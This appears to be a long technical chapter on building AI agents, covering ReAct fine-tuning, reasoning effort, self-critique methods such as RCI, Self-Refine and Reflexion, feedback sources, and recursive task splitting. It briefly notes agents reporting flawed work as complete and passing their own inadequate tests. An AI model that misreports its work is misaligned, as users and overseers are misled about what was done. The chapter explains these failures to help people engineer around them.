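A developer who relies on prompting has to write new examples for each kind of task, and some models still can't follow them. Training offers a way around this, and the original paper included a small trial of it. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 HotpotQA trajectories in which ReAct prompting had led to the right answer, then used them to fine-tune, or further train, two smaller versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters.

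With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on these smaller models, but it was the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on reasoning without searches, worked much less well. The researchers argue that such training teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas ReAct trajectories teach it how to look facts up.

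Developers now do this on a much larger scale. A 2025 article in The Decoder, *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to use tools. It also describes an interface that keeps the model's reasoning between tool calls, so the model doesn't have to rebuild its plan after each result. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, developers can switch reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Computer use* documentation states that Gemini 3 models return each suggested action with the reason for it, much like a ReAct thought.

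Models now also learn the actions during training. ReAct prompts had to show the model what a valid command looks like. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the definitions of the screen actions are built into the model, and developers can neither supply nor change them. Smaller specialised models listed by Aggarwal and colleagues, such as UI-TARS, Fara-1.5 and Qwen-CUA, follow the same approach.

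The shift was gradual. In its February 2026 documentation, Anthropic still suggested a ReAct-like prompt that told the model to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the step had worked, and "explicitly show your thinking".

With a model trained to reason, a developer usually chooses an effort setting instead of writing sample thoughts. A higher setting makes the model reason more before it acts, which can shorten the whole task. At low effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview repeated failed actions, much like the loops of 2022. Aggarwal and colleagues found that at medium effort it generated about two and a half times as much text but needed 32.5 model calls per task instead of 56.0, and its OSWorld score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its Claude 4.6 models, which produced less text with a little reasoning than with none, because they made fewer mistakes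 and needed fewer retries.

More reasoning effort does not always improve results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but took 127 seconds per task at low and 250 at medium. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added only another 0.2 points, while taking 49% more time and costing 72% more. Aggarwal and colleagues advise starting at low or medium effort and raising it only if the results improve.

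Requiring extra thoughts can make an agent perform worse. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on customer-service and phone-assistant tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user. In one set-up, the agent had to call a "thinking" function before every reply or tool call. In another, the agent was prompted to write a thought first, as in ReAct.

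All six models tested did worse on 115 retail tasks with the thinking function, some only slightly. GPT-5 fell from 75.2% to 73.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 73.0% to 66.4%. On 50 airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 58% to 20%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gained about 4 points.

The researchers found that agents with forced thoughts told users less. This matters because the user can't see the search results. If an agent finds two possible flights and doesn't describe both, the user may accept a poor option. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 long replies per task without forced thoughts and 0.40 with them. But the number hardly changed for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores also fell, so fewer long replies can't explain all the losses. Instructing agents to share information with the user improved results across several model families, and is a better first remedy than more thinking when an agent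 leaves its user poorly informed.

### What goes into an agent's prompt now

Prompt engineering means writing and testing the text a model receives along with its task. For a computer-using agent, this text is mainly instructions and tool descriptions, sometimes with examples or reusable written procedures. Much of the current advice comes from the companies that sell the models, often without published measurements to support it.

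Instructions have become shorter. One sample task in OpenAI's guide to computer use has a one-sentence prompt, "Create a visitor badge for Mira." For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises starting with the smallest prompt that works rather than keeping every instruction written for an older model. Telling the model to reason is also much less useful than it was. *OpenAI Models Prompting Guide Analysis*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, lists "think step by step" as unnecessary or harmful for reasoning models. The wording of other instructions can still matter a lot. In its guide to GPT-5.1, OpenAI reports that small changes often made agents in commercial use much more reliable. The information-sharing instruction tested by Li and colleagues independently supports this.

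Developers now put some of the advice they once gave in instructions or examples into tool descriptions. In one sample program, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a tool that runs Python on a desktop. In the tool's description, OpenAI tells the model to look at a screenshot before acting and to check the screen again after a short group of actions. The description also lists the available functions and which coordinates to use. The model can't work out these details by reasoning, because they depend on how the developer built the harness.

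Worked examples are now optional for most tasks. *Computer Use (Beta)*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's documentation for its October 2024 tool, recommended adding screenshots and tool calls from successful runs when a task would recur. The sample tasks in OpenAI's 2026 guide include no examples, and the third-party summary suggests trying a reasoning model without them first. An example may still help with a fixed routine, such as filling in a company's own order form. The results of Verma and colleagues suggest that it should come from the same kind of task, although they are based on much older models.

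For a recurring job, a developer can instead write a reusable procedure, often called a skill, that the agent can load when needed. The skill can list the steps and known exceptions without including a full recording of one run. OpenAI, for example, offers a skill that a coding agent can follow to move a software project to GPT-5.6. Skills need testing, because an incomplete one can limit a capable model's performance, as the command-line skills did in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

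For the invoice task, a current prompt could read:

> Find the invoice with the latest date in the inbox, including messages not on the screen. Enter its total, with tax, in cell C12 of the expenses spreadsheet and save the file in its current format. If two invoices have that date, ask me which one to use.

This prompt specifies whether "amount" includes tax and what to do about a tie, which the screen may not show. The original request specified neither, so an agent that reasoned well could still have guessed wrong. The new prompt doesn't include sample thoughts or a list of clicks.

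## Adding feedback and self-criticism

Even with a clear prompt, the agent in the invoice example can misread the amount or click on the wrong row, and it then has to notice and repair the mistake. Information about the mistake can come from outside the model, for example from an error message or a user's reply. Researchers call this external feedback, and they call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its output without such information. Several well-known methods from 2023 combined both, and researchers have since argued about which of the two produced the gains.

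### How RCI works

Kim and colleagues call their method Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). In its simplest form, explicit RCI, the model answers a question, receives the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", lists the problems, and rewrites the answer to fix them. In implicit RCI, the model rewrites its output without listing problems first.

For computer tasks, the method applies explicit RCI to the plan and implicit RCI to each action. In outline:

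```
plan = model(task)
critique = model(task, plan, "find problems with this plan")
plan = model(task, plan, critique)

repeat until the task ends:
    action = model(task, plan, earlier actions)     # task grounding
    action = model(action, HTML of current page)    # state grounding
    repeat at most 3 times, while no allowed pattern matches:
        action = model(action, allowed patterns)    # agent grounding
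    execute(action)
```

Task grounding makes the action serve the goal, and the plan also helps the model track its progress. State grounding turns a description such as "the email from Bob" into the address of one element in the page's HTML. Agent grounding corrects the action's format. The harness accepted five kinds of instruction, such as typing text or clicking on an element. If a command matched none of them, the next prompt included an error message and a request for a valid command. This check is external feedback because a conventional program does the matching.

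In one task, the agent had to answer Clarinda's email with the text "Vel id at.". The model's first typing action left out the final full stop, and state grounding added it. But the same step can make a correct action wrong. In another task, the agent had to click the button labelled "x" in a dialog box. The plan correctly named the Close button, but state grounding changed it to OK. Kim and colleagues left the step out for that task.

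### Results on MiniWoB++

The researchers tested RCI on 55 tasks, with two or three demonstrations per task in the prompt. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4 for some of the tasks. RCI's average success rate was 41 percentage points higher than that of WebN-T5, a language model fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations. CC-Net scored higher than RCI, but RCI scored about 6 points higher than a version of CC-Net that wasn't given the list of text to type.

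These averages cover only pages short enough for the models of early 2023. Kim and colleagues left out tasks such as booking a flight because the HTML did not fit in the context, and they limited the email and social media pages to between three and six items.

To test which steps mattered, the researchers removed one at a time on a small set of easy, medium and hard tasks. Each removal lowered the overall success rate by about the same amount. Without the format step, the success rate on the easy tasks fell by 60%. The experiment is weaker evidence about self-criticism, because removing task grounding removed the whole plan along with its critique. The format step also depends on an external check.

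RCI did badly on tasks that require thinking ahead. In one, the agent had to find a number from 0 to 9, with feedback after each guess. It planned to type every digit in turn, which could take more than 50 steps, and it sometimes strayed from the plan and could not recover. It succeeded 20% of the time, while CC-Net always succeeded. At noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the agent won 56% of its games and CC-Net won 83%. The agent failed to block an opponent who was one move from winning, and it built lines that the opponent had already blocked. It also often failed to work out how many times to press the down arrow to reach a word in an autocomplete list. That list does not yet exist when the model criticises its plan.

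### The catch in the reasoning results

Kim and colleagues also tested RCI on eight sets of questions that do not involve operating a computer. RCI raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.95% to 85.43%, and it raised scores on the other seven sets too.

However, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer, and it got up to two more tries at each wrong one. Someone using the model to solve a new problem would not have the correct answer.

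The researchers disclosed this and repeated the test without the signal. They wrote that RCI then equalled plain prompting on half the sets and did worse on the others. Their table shows lower scores on seven of the eight, although two of those differences are under 2 points. Scores fell to 72.83% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 46.06% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the same pattern. When GPT-3.5 stopped revising as soon as its answer matched the correct one, its score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would do almost as well. Each question has five options, so two guesses among the remaining four would correct half of the wrong answers and raise the score to 87.9%.

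### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and w the share of right answers that it spoils. After the revision, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, a(1 − w), and those that were wrong and got repaired, (1 − a)r. Therefore

new accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r.

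This is higher than a only if

(1 − a)r > aw.

RCI's result on GSM8K shows how much the stop signal mattered. With no right answers spoiled (w = 0), the rise in accuracy from a = 0.78 to 0.855 implies that revision fixed 34% of the wrong ones (r = 0.34). If it had also spoiled one right answer in ten, accuracy would have been 0.777, slightly below where it started. The break-even point is w = 0.096, and it falls as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. At a = 0.95 and the same r, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 1.8% of the right answers.

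In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent formula and measured the rates without a stop signal. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 33.8% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed 4.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0%. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had fewer wrong answers to correct, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

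Prompts that make a model repair more of its wrong answers also tend to make it spoil more of its right ones. With a small Llama 3 model, averaged over three tests, a prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the share of right answers spoiled from 9% to 4%, but also lowered the share of wrong answers repaired from 29% to 15%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the share repaired to 49% and the share spoiled to 32%. Yang and colleagues improved both rates by fine-tuning models on examples in which a first answer, right or wrong, is followed by the right final one.

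### Can a model correct itself without new information?

Huang and colleagues also tested revision with no signal. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered every question in the tests, and GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the stop signal |
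|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably also collapsed because the wrong options are often plausible, and an instruction to find problems pushes the model towards a different answer.

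Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They argued that phrases such as "find problems" hint that the answer is wrong. They replaced these phrases with neutral wording and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. All four main models then improved by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points across several tests. With the earlier wording, GPT-4's average fell by more than 8 points.

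The prompts' wording probably explains more of the disagreement than the temperature does, because Huang and colleagues ran two of their models at temperature zero and both got worse. Their mildest prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain, and with it GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by half a percentage point, or one question in 200. The two studies are therefore not far apart on strong models. Asking for a neutral review changes their accuracy little, although a leading prompt can lower it a lot.

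Even the small gains from self-criticism may come from extra reasoning rather than from finding errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer CommonSenseQA without giving reasons, it scored 75.35%. Having it review its answers, giving reasons first, raised the score to 75.92%. Asking for reasons in the first prompt produced the same score with one call instead of three.

Formatting can also produce measured gains. In tests on small and mid-sized models, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) traced nearly all of the apparent effect of revision to whether the scoring program could read the answers. With one set of prompts, many revised answers were unreadable, so revision seemed to hurt. With repaired prompts, most of the unreadable answers were first answers, and revision seemed to help. When both answers were readable, the change was small and stable. Making a command readable does help an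 agent, as RCI's format step showed, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

When a model reviews its own answer, it can make the answer worse, often by finding a fault that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their work. In about 70% of the answers that got worse, the model had criticised something that was correct.

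### Models trained to reason

Current models often check their work before they answer, without a separate prompt. Kang, Deng and colleagues measured what this checking achieves in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight models trained to reason, and used another model to mark every place where a candidate answer appeared. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

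More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Unlike in Huang and colleagues' study, reflection did not make the models' answers worse overall, but the models still found few of their own errors.

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on solutions that contained different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the training data raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were right more often. They suggest that solutions with more reflection expose the model to several routes to the same result.

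Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared five models with human crowdworkers. Each answered questions, then later saw their answers again without any new information and could keep or change them. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, much as if they had answered again from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, went from 94.8% to 95.3%. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

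The models showed some ability to detect their errors, since they changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, but they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

In a further test, the researchers told each model only whether its answer was right. All five did better than with self-review. GPT-4o, for example, scored 86.5% instead of 79.1%. Much of the gain came from the models leaving right answers alone, which brought w almost to zero. The feedback often did little to raise r, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly corrected more wrong answers than random guessing among the other options would have.

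Tao and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. That is too strong as a general rule, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In those cases, the extra computation in a second pass is useful even though it adds no new information.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested self-review on SAT problems. In these problems, the model has to find true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true, and it can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. Self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Claude corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude corrected only 20% of its wrong answers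 and changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score fell slightly.

Stav and colleagues also found that, within one large benchmark, self-review helped more on types of question that were easier to verify. Even strong models gained little when answers were harder to check. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

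Both kinds of checking occur in office work. A model can compare a draft with a list of required headings if both are in its context, but rereading its notes will not reveal whether the inbox contains a later invoice. Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent can scroll down the inbox and look, so it can correct itself using external feedback.

### Self-Refine and work with no single right answer

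Self-criticism seems to work better when the aim is to improve quality than when there is a fixed answer. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt contained all the earlier drafts and comments. The method raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. In dialogue writing, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time.

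On maths problems, GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points. The comments were of little use, since ChatGPT's comment on 94% of its own solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5 points.

Specific comments helped more than general ones. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with comments that named a phrase and suggested a change, 31.2% with general comments, and 0% with no comments.

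Some of the gains may come from instructions that were missing from the first prompt. On a task that required writing text with 20 to 30 given words, Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the original prompt lacked a clear instruction to use all the words. When they added one, the first draft alone covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered coverage to 75.1%. A developer who wants an agent to check its work against a list of requirements should therefore put the list in the first prompt too.

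### Reflexion: lessons for the next attempt

RCI and Self-Refine revise an output within one attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent retry a failed task with written advice from the previous attempt. An evaluator, which can be a simple program or a model, scores the trajectory. If the attempt failed, a model uses the trajectory and the score to write a short lesson. The harness resets the task and adds the lesson to the next prompt, keeping at most the last three lessons. The model's weights do not change.

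In one household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug, went looking for the lamp, and failed. It concluded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it did so and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues tested this on the 134 ALFWorld games that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. A simple rule detected a failure when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or when it took more than 30 actions. With lessons, the agent solved 130 games (97%) within 12 rounds of retries, about 22 percentage points more than when it retried without them. This isn't comparable with ReAct's 71%, which came from single attempts. The games also signal when a task is complete and let the agent start over, whereas an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the email back, even if it writes a lesson about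 the mistake.

The results on programming problems show how much the method depends on its evaluator. The agent wrote its own tests for each program and revised the program if it failed them. GPT-4 improved from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems, HumanEval, but fell from 80% to 77% on another, MBPP. The agent submitted programs that passed its own tests without further revision, and 16.3% of these were wrong on MBPP, compared with only 1.4% on HumanEval.

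A smaller experiment on 50 hard problems in the language Rust separated the effects of tests and written lessons. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems directly and 68% with both tests and lessons. It still solved 60% with tests alone, but only 52% with lessons alone, because it kept editing programs that already worked. Each change from 60% is only four problems, but the drop without tests fits the other evidence on revision without feedback.

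Reflexion also failed to help on the shopping site WebShop. The researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving. The lessons it generated were not useful, and it could not produce sufficiently different searches.

### Which feedback to use on computer tasks

Sources of feedback differ in what they can show about a finished task. The table lists them in the order an agent could sensibly rely on them for routine work. This order is based on judgement, not measurement, and favours sources that show the actual result and require few resources.

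| Source | What it could reveal in the invoice task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the saved file | C12 is empty, or the file did not save | The amount comes from the wrong invoice |
| A test | C12 contains text instead of a number | Anything the author of the test did not think of |
| An error message | The file is locked | Any action that runs normally on the wrong item |
| A second model | The agent overlooked a later invoice | A misreading that both models share |
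| The user | Which of two invoices the user meant | Details that the user does not open and check |

Re-reading comes first because it takes little work and an agent can do it on almost any task. The agent has to reopen the file, since rereading its earlier steps would only show what it believed it did. This check shows whether the file contains the intended value, but not whether that value was the right one.

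A good test can be a stronger check than re-reading, particularly if it compares the result with an independent figure, such as the total in an accounting system. Most one-off office tasks have no such test. If the agent writes one, it may build its own misunderstanding into the test, as happened on MBPP.

Error messages take no extra work to obtain and usually point to a real problem, but the absence of an error, like an exit code of zero, is weak evidence of success.

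A second model adds little if it sees only the first one's answer. Tao and colleagues found that models tended to revise an answer towards what they would have produced themselves, which helped mainly when the reviewer was the stronger model. Debate between copies of one model also gains little for the computation it uses. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems and got 83.0% from nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%. A reviewer is more useful if it can open the source files itself, such as an invoice or a spreadsheet, but it can still repeat the first model's misreading, as the final check in the StateAct harness often did.

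The user comes last only because each question takes up a person's time. If the request is ambiguous, or the next action is a payment, the agent should ask before it acts. Users can miss errors, especially since agents often report flawed work as complete. Users can also be wrong, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading feedback easily biased a model.

Feedback from any source should locate the error. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, cites research from 2024 in which models corrected their reasoning better after learning where the mistake was. If the feedback is only "The spreadsheet is wrong", the agent has to search every step and may change a cell that was right. With "C12 contains the amount from the invoice of 2 June, and there is a later one of 30 June", the agent knows which cell to change and which invoice to check.

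## Splitting a task through recursive calls

An agent's context can easily hold one invoice but may not hold 1,000. The agent can handle a job of that size with recursive calls, each of which gives part of the job to a fresh copy of a model.

Researchers use "recursion" for three methods. In RCI, a model revises one output several times, without using recursive calls to split the task. In task splitting, a model hands a subtask, such as reading invoices 1 to 100, to another model call. In a Recursive Language Model, a model writes code that calls models on pieces of a long input.

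### Splitting when a direct attempt fails

Each split adds calls, so an agent can try the whole task first and split it only if the attempt fails. Prasad and colleagues called this "as-needed decomposition" in the title of their 2024 paper on ADaPT. One way to write the idea is:

```
solve(task, depth):
    result = attempt(task)
    if check(task, result): return result
    if depth == max_depth or the budget is spent: return FAILED
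    parts = split(task)
    results = [solve(part, depth + 1) for part in parts]
    if FAILED in results: return FAILED
    result = combine(task, results)
    return result if check(task, result) else FAILED
```

`attempt` and `split` call a model, while `check` and `combine` can be ordinary code. The depth limit and the budget guarantee that the process ends. Without them, a model could pass its entire task to a copy of itself, which could do the same. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing an agent's context, adds a further safeguard by requiring a sub-agent to state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping before it can delegate.

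A fixed limit is crude, because easy tasks finish early and hard ones may need more steps. A model's stated confidence is no better guide, since it is least reliable on the hardest cases. Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, propose measuring whether the order of work still matters. If θ is what the system currently holds, P_e adds a piece of evidence e, and Q tidies up the conclusions, then the "order-gap" is

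Ω(θ; e) = ‖Q(P_e(θ)) − P_e(Q(θ))‖.

A small gap suggests that further reading won't change the answer much, though the answer may still be wrong. The proposal includes a small worked example but no test on a language model. For a folder with a known number of files, a simpler rule is to stop when every file has a checked entry.

### A folder of 1,000 invoices

Suppose the agent has to list the supplier, date and total of 1,000 invoices in a spreadsheet and add up the totals. It could proceed as follows:

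1. A script lists the files and divides them into ten batches of 100.
2. The main agent writes a brief for each batch and starts ten calls.
3. Each call returns one row per file and a list of invoices it found unclear.
4. A script checks that every file appears exactly once and that the dates and amounts are valid. A separate call compares the rows with the invoices.
5. Any batch that fails runs again, with the reason for the failure in its brief.
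6. A script joins the tables and adds up the totals.

A fresh call starts without the main agent's conversation, so the brief has to be complete. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the permitted files and tools, the return format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The delegation call in *AOrchestra* (2026) also has a field for what the main agent learned from earlier attempts.

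If each batch has a 99% chance of being entirely right, and errors in different batches are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If the checks detect every failed batch and a retry also succeeds 99% of the time, each batch ends up right with probability 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999. The chance that the whole folder is right is then 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

That improvement depends on how many failed batches the checks detect. If they detect only half, the figure is 95.1%. The script in step 4 would catch a missing row but not a misread total. Retries can also repeat the same mistake, as they often did in the Artificial Analysis study of office work. Errors may not be independent across calls. If the brief doesn't specify whether totals include tax, all ten calls could make the same wrong choice.

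### How a Recursive Language Model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply recursive calls to inputs that are too long for a model's context. Their harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, is told only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it. In outline:

```
session = new Python session, with context = the input
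history = [length and beginning of the input]
repeat:
    code = root_model(history)
    output = session.run(code)     # the code may call llm_query(text)
    add code and the start of output to history
    if the session holds a final answer: return it
```

With ordinary delegation, the agent writes out each subtask, which limits it to a few at a time. A root model can instead write a short loop that calls `llm_query` on each of 1,000 invoices. It can also return a variable as its answer, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in a single response.

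In one test, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents (8.3 million tokens) for the winner of a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. It wrote code to look for words such as "festival", found a promising article, and called a model to read it. Two more calls confirmed the name. The attempt cost $0.079.

### Results, costs and failures

Zhang and colleagues released the paper in December 2025, and the figures below come from a 2026 revision. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code. Each BrowseComp+ question requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list and compare the counts. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to list every pair of users that meets a condition. GPT-5 was the root model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. At depth 1, the sub-calls go to a plain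 model, and at greater depths the sub-calls can make further calls.

| Method, with GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2m | 6m–11m | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising when the context fills up | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
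| Recursive Language Model, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp+, most of the gain came from keeping the documents outside the context, since OpenCode scored highest without the recursive method. Sub-calls helped most when nearly every line needed a judgement that code can't make. GPT-5 alone scored almost zero on OOLONG-Pairs even though the input fits easily in its context of 272,000 tokens, so length was not the only difficulty.

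At depth 1, the average cost per task ranged from $0.11 on CodeQA to $0.99 on BrowseComp+. On OOLONG it was $0.43, about three times the cost of GPT-5 alone. The median run cost less than that of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. The harness also made its calls one after another, which was slow.

Qwen3-Coder, an open model, used the method less well. It sometimes made a separate call for every line, leading to thousands of calls for one simple question. In one OOLONG-Pairs task, it worked out the answer and stored it in a variable, then repeated the work several times and finally typed out a different, wrong answer instead of returning the stored one. It also made many coding errors, and deeper recursion spread them to the sub-calls. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2.

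### How much the sub-calls add

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of these tests and concluded that recursion is not the main source of the gains. The table shows how many points sub-calls added to or subtracted from the score in each study.

| Test | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, repeat | Qwen3-Coder, original | Qwen3-Coder, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
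| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, the effect of sub-calls changed direction between the studies for both models, so much of it is probably chance. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so a difference of four points is just two questions. On OOLONG, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons, which fits the view that they are useful for judging many separate items.

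Alizadeh and colleagues improved scores more by generating eight programs for each question. They kept the programs that gave the most common answer, then chose among them using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised Qwen3-Coder's BrowseComp+ score from 37.1 to 59.7. They also found that recursion often lowered scores when the input fit in the model's context window.

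A small reproduction by Wang (2026), *Think, But Don't Overthink*, supports the same conclusion. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on shorter OOLONG inputs when it read them directly, 60.0% at recursion depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 100% to 85% and then 70% as depth increased, while the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so small differences mean little. In one failure, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The question's odd wording may have contributed.

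### What the theory proves about bounded contexts

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied what a model can compute if no single context may exceed a length S. In their recursive model, a call pauses the current context and opens a new one. When the new context returns an answer, the harness adds the answer to the paused context and deletes the rest of the new one. The paused contexts can together be far longer than S, but the model reads only one context at a time.

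| Method | What a context of length S allows | If S is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Computations of at most about S² steps | P |
| Summaries, or recursion to a fixed depth | Computations that need memory of about S | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | Computations of up to 2^O(S) steps | EXPTIME |

The right-hand column lists the standard classes of problems solvable in polynomial time (P), polynomial memory (PSPACE) and exponential time (EXPTIME). Yang and colleagues prove that no method confined to one context can exceed the limit for summaries. Deep recursion can exceed it if PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, as most theorists believe.

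The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and the network it constructs makes no mistakes. The recursion may have to be exponentially deep and solve the same subtask many times. Each call's context must also be large enough to hold the input that the call needs to read.

The researchers also trained three small networks on records of a search through positions in 4×4 Go. The recursive network correctly reproduced 91.8% of new searches, compared with 73.4% for a network that had everything in one context and 71.0% for one that could erase its working and keep summaries. On longer searches than those in training, the networks scored 38.5%, 1.0% and 5.6% respectively. In a second experiment, a recursive model with 3 billion parameters scored 64% on hard logic puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 48.8%. The second result is weaker evidence for recursion, because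 the researchers had trained their model on easier puzzles of the same kind but only prompted GPT-4o.

### Training on short tasks and testing on longer ones

Hiding information from a model can also change what it learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network read all the working. The other read each subproblem in its own context, so it solved double(2) without seeing the rest of the expression.

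With enough training data, both networks were nearly perfect on expressions like those in training. When the working was 1.5 to 2 times longer than the training limit, the isolated network scored 99.6% and the network with access to everything scored 14.2%. Tests with planted clues suggest why. In one, a value from an earlier step always equalled the final answer during training. The network with full access learned to copy that value, and its accuracy fell to 7.0% when the two no longer matched. The isolated network had no access to the value and scored 87.3%.

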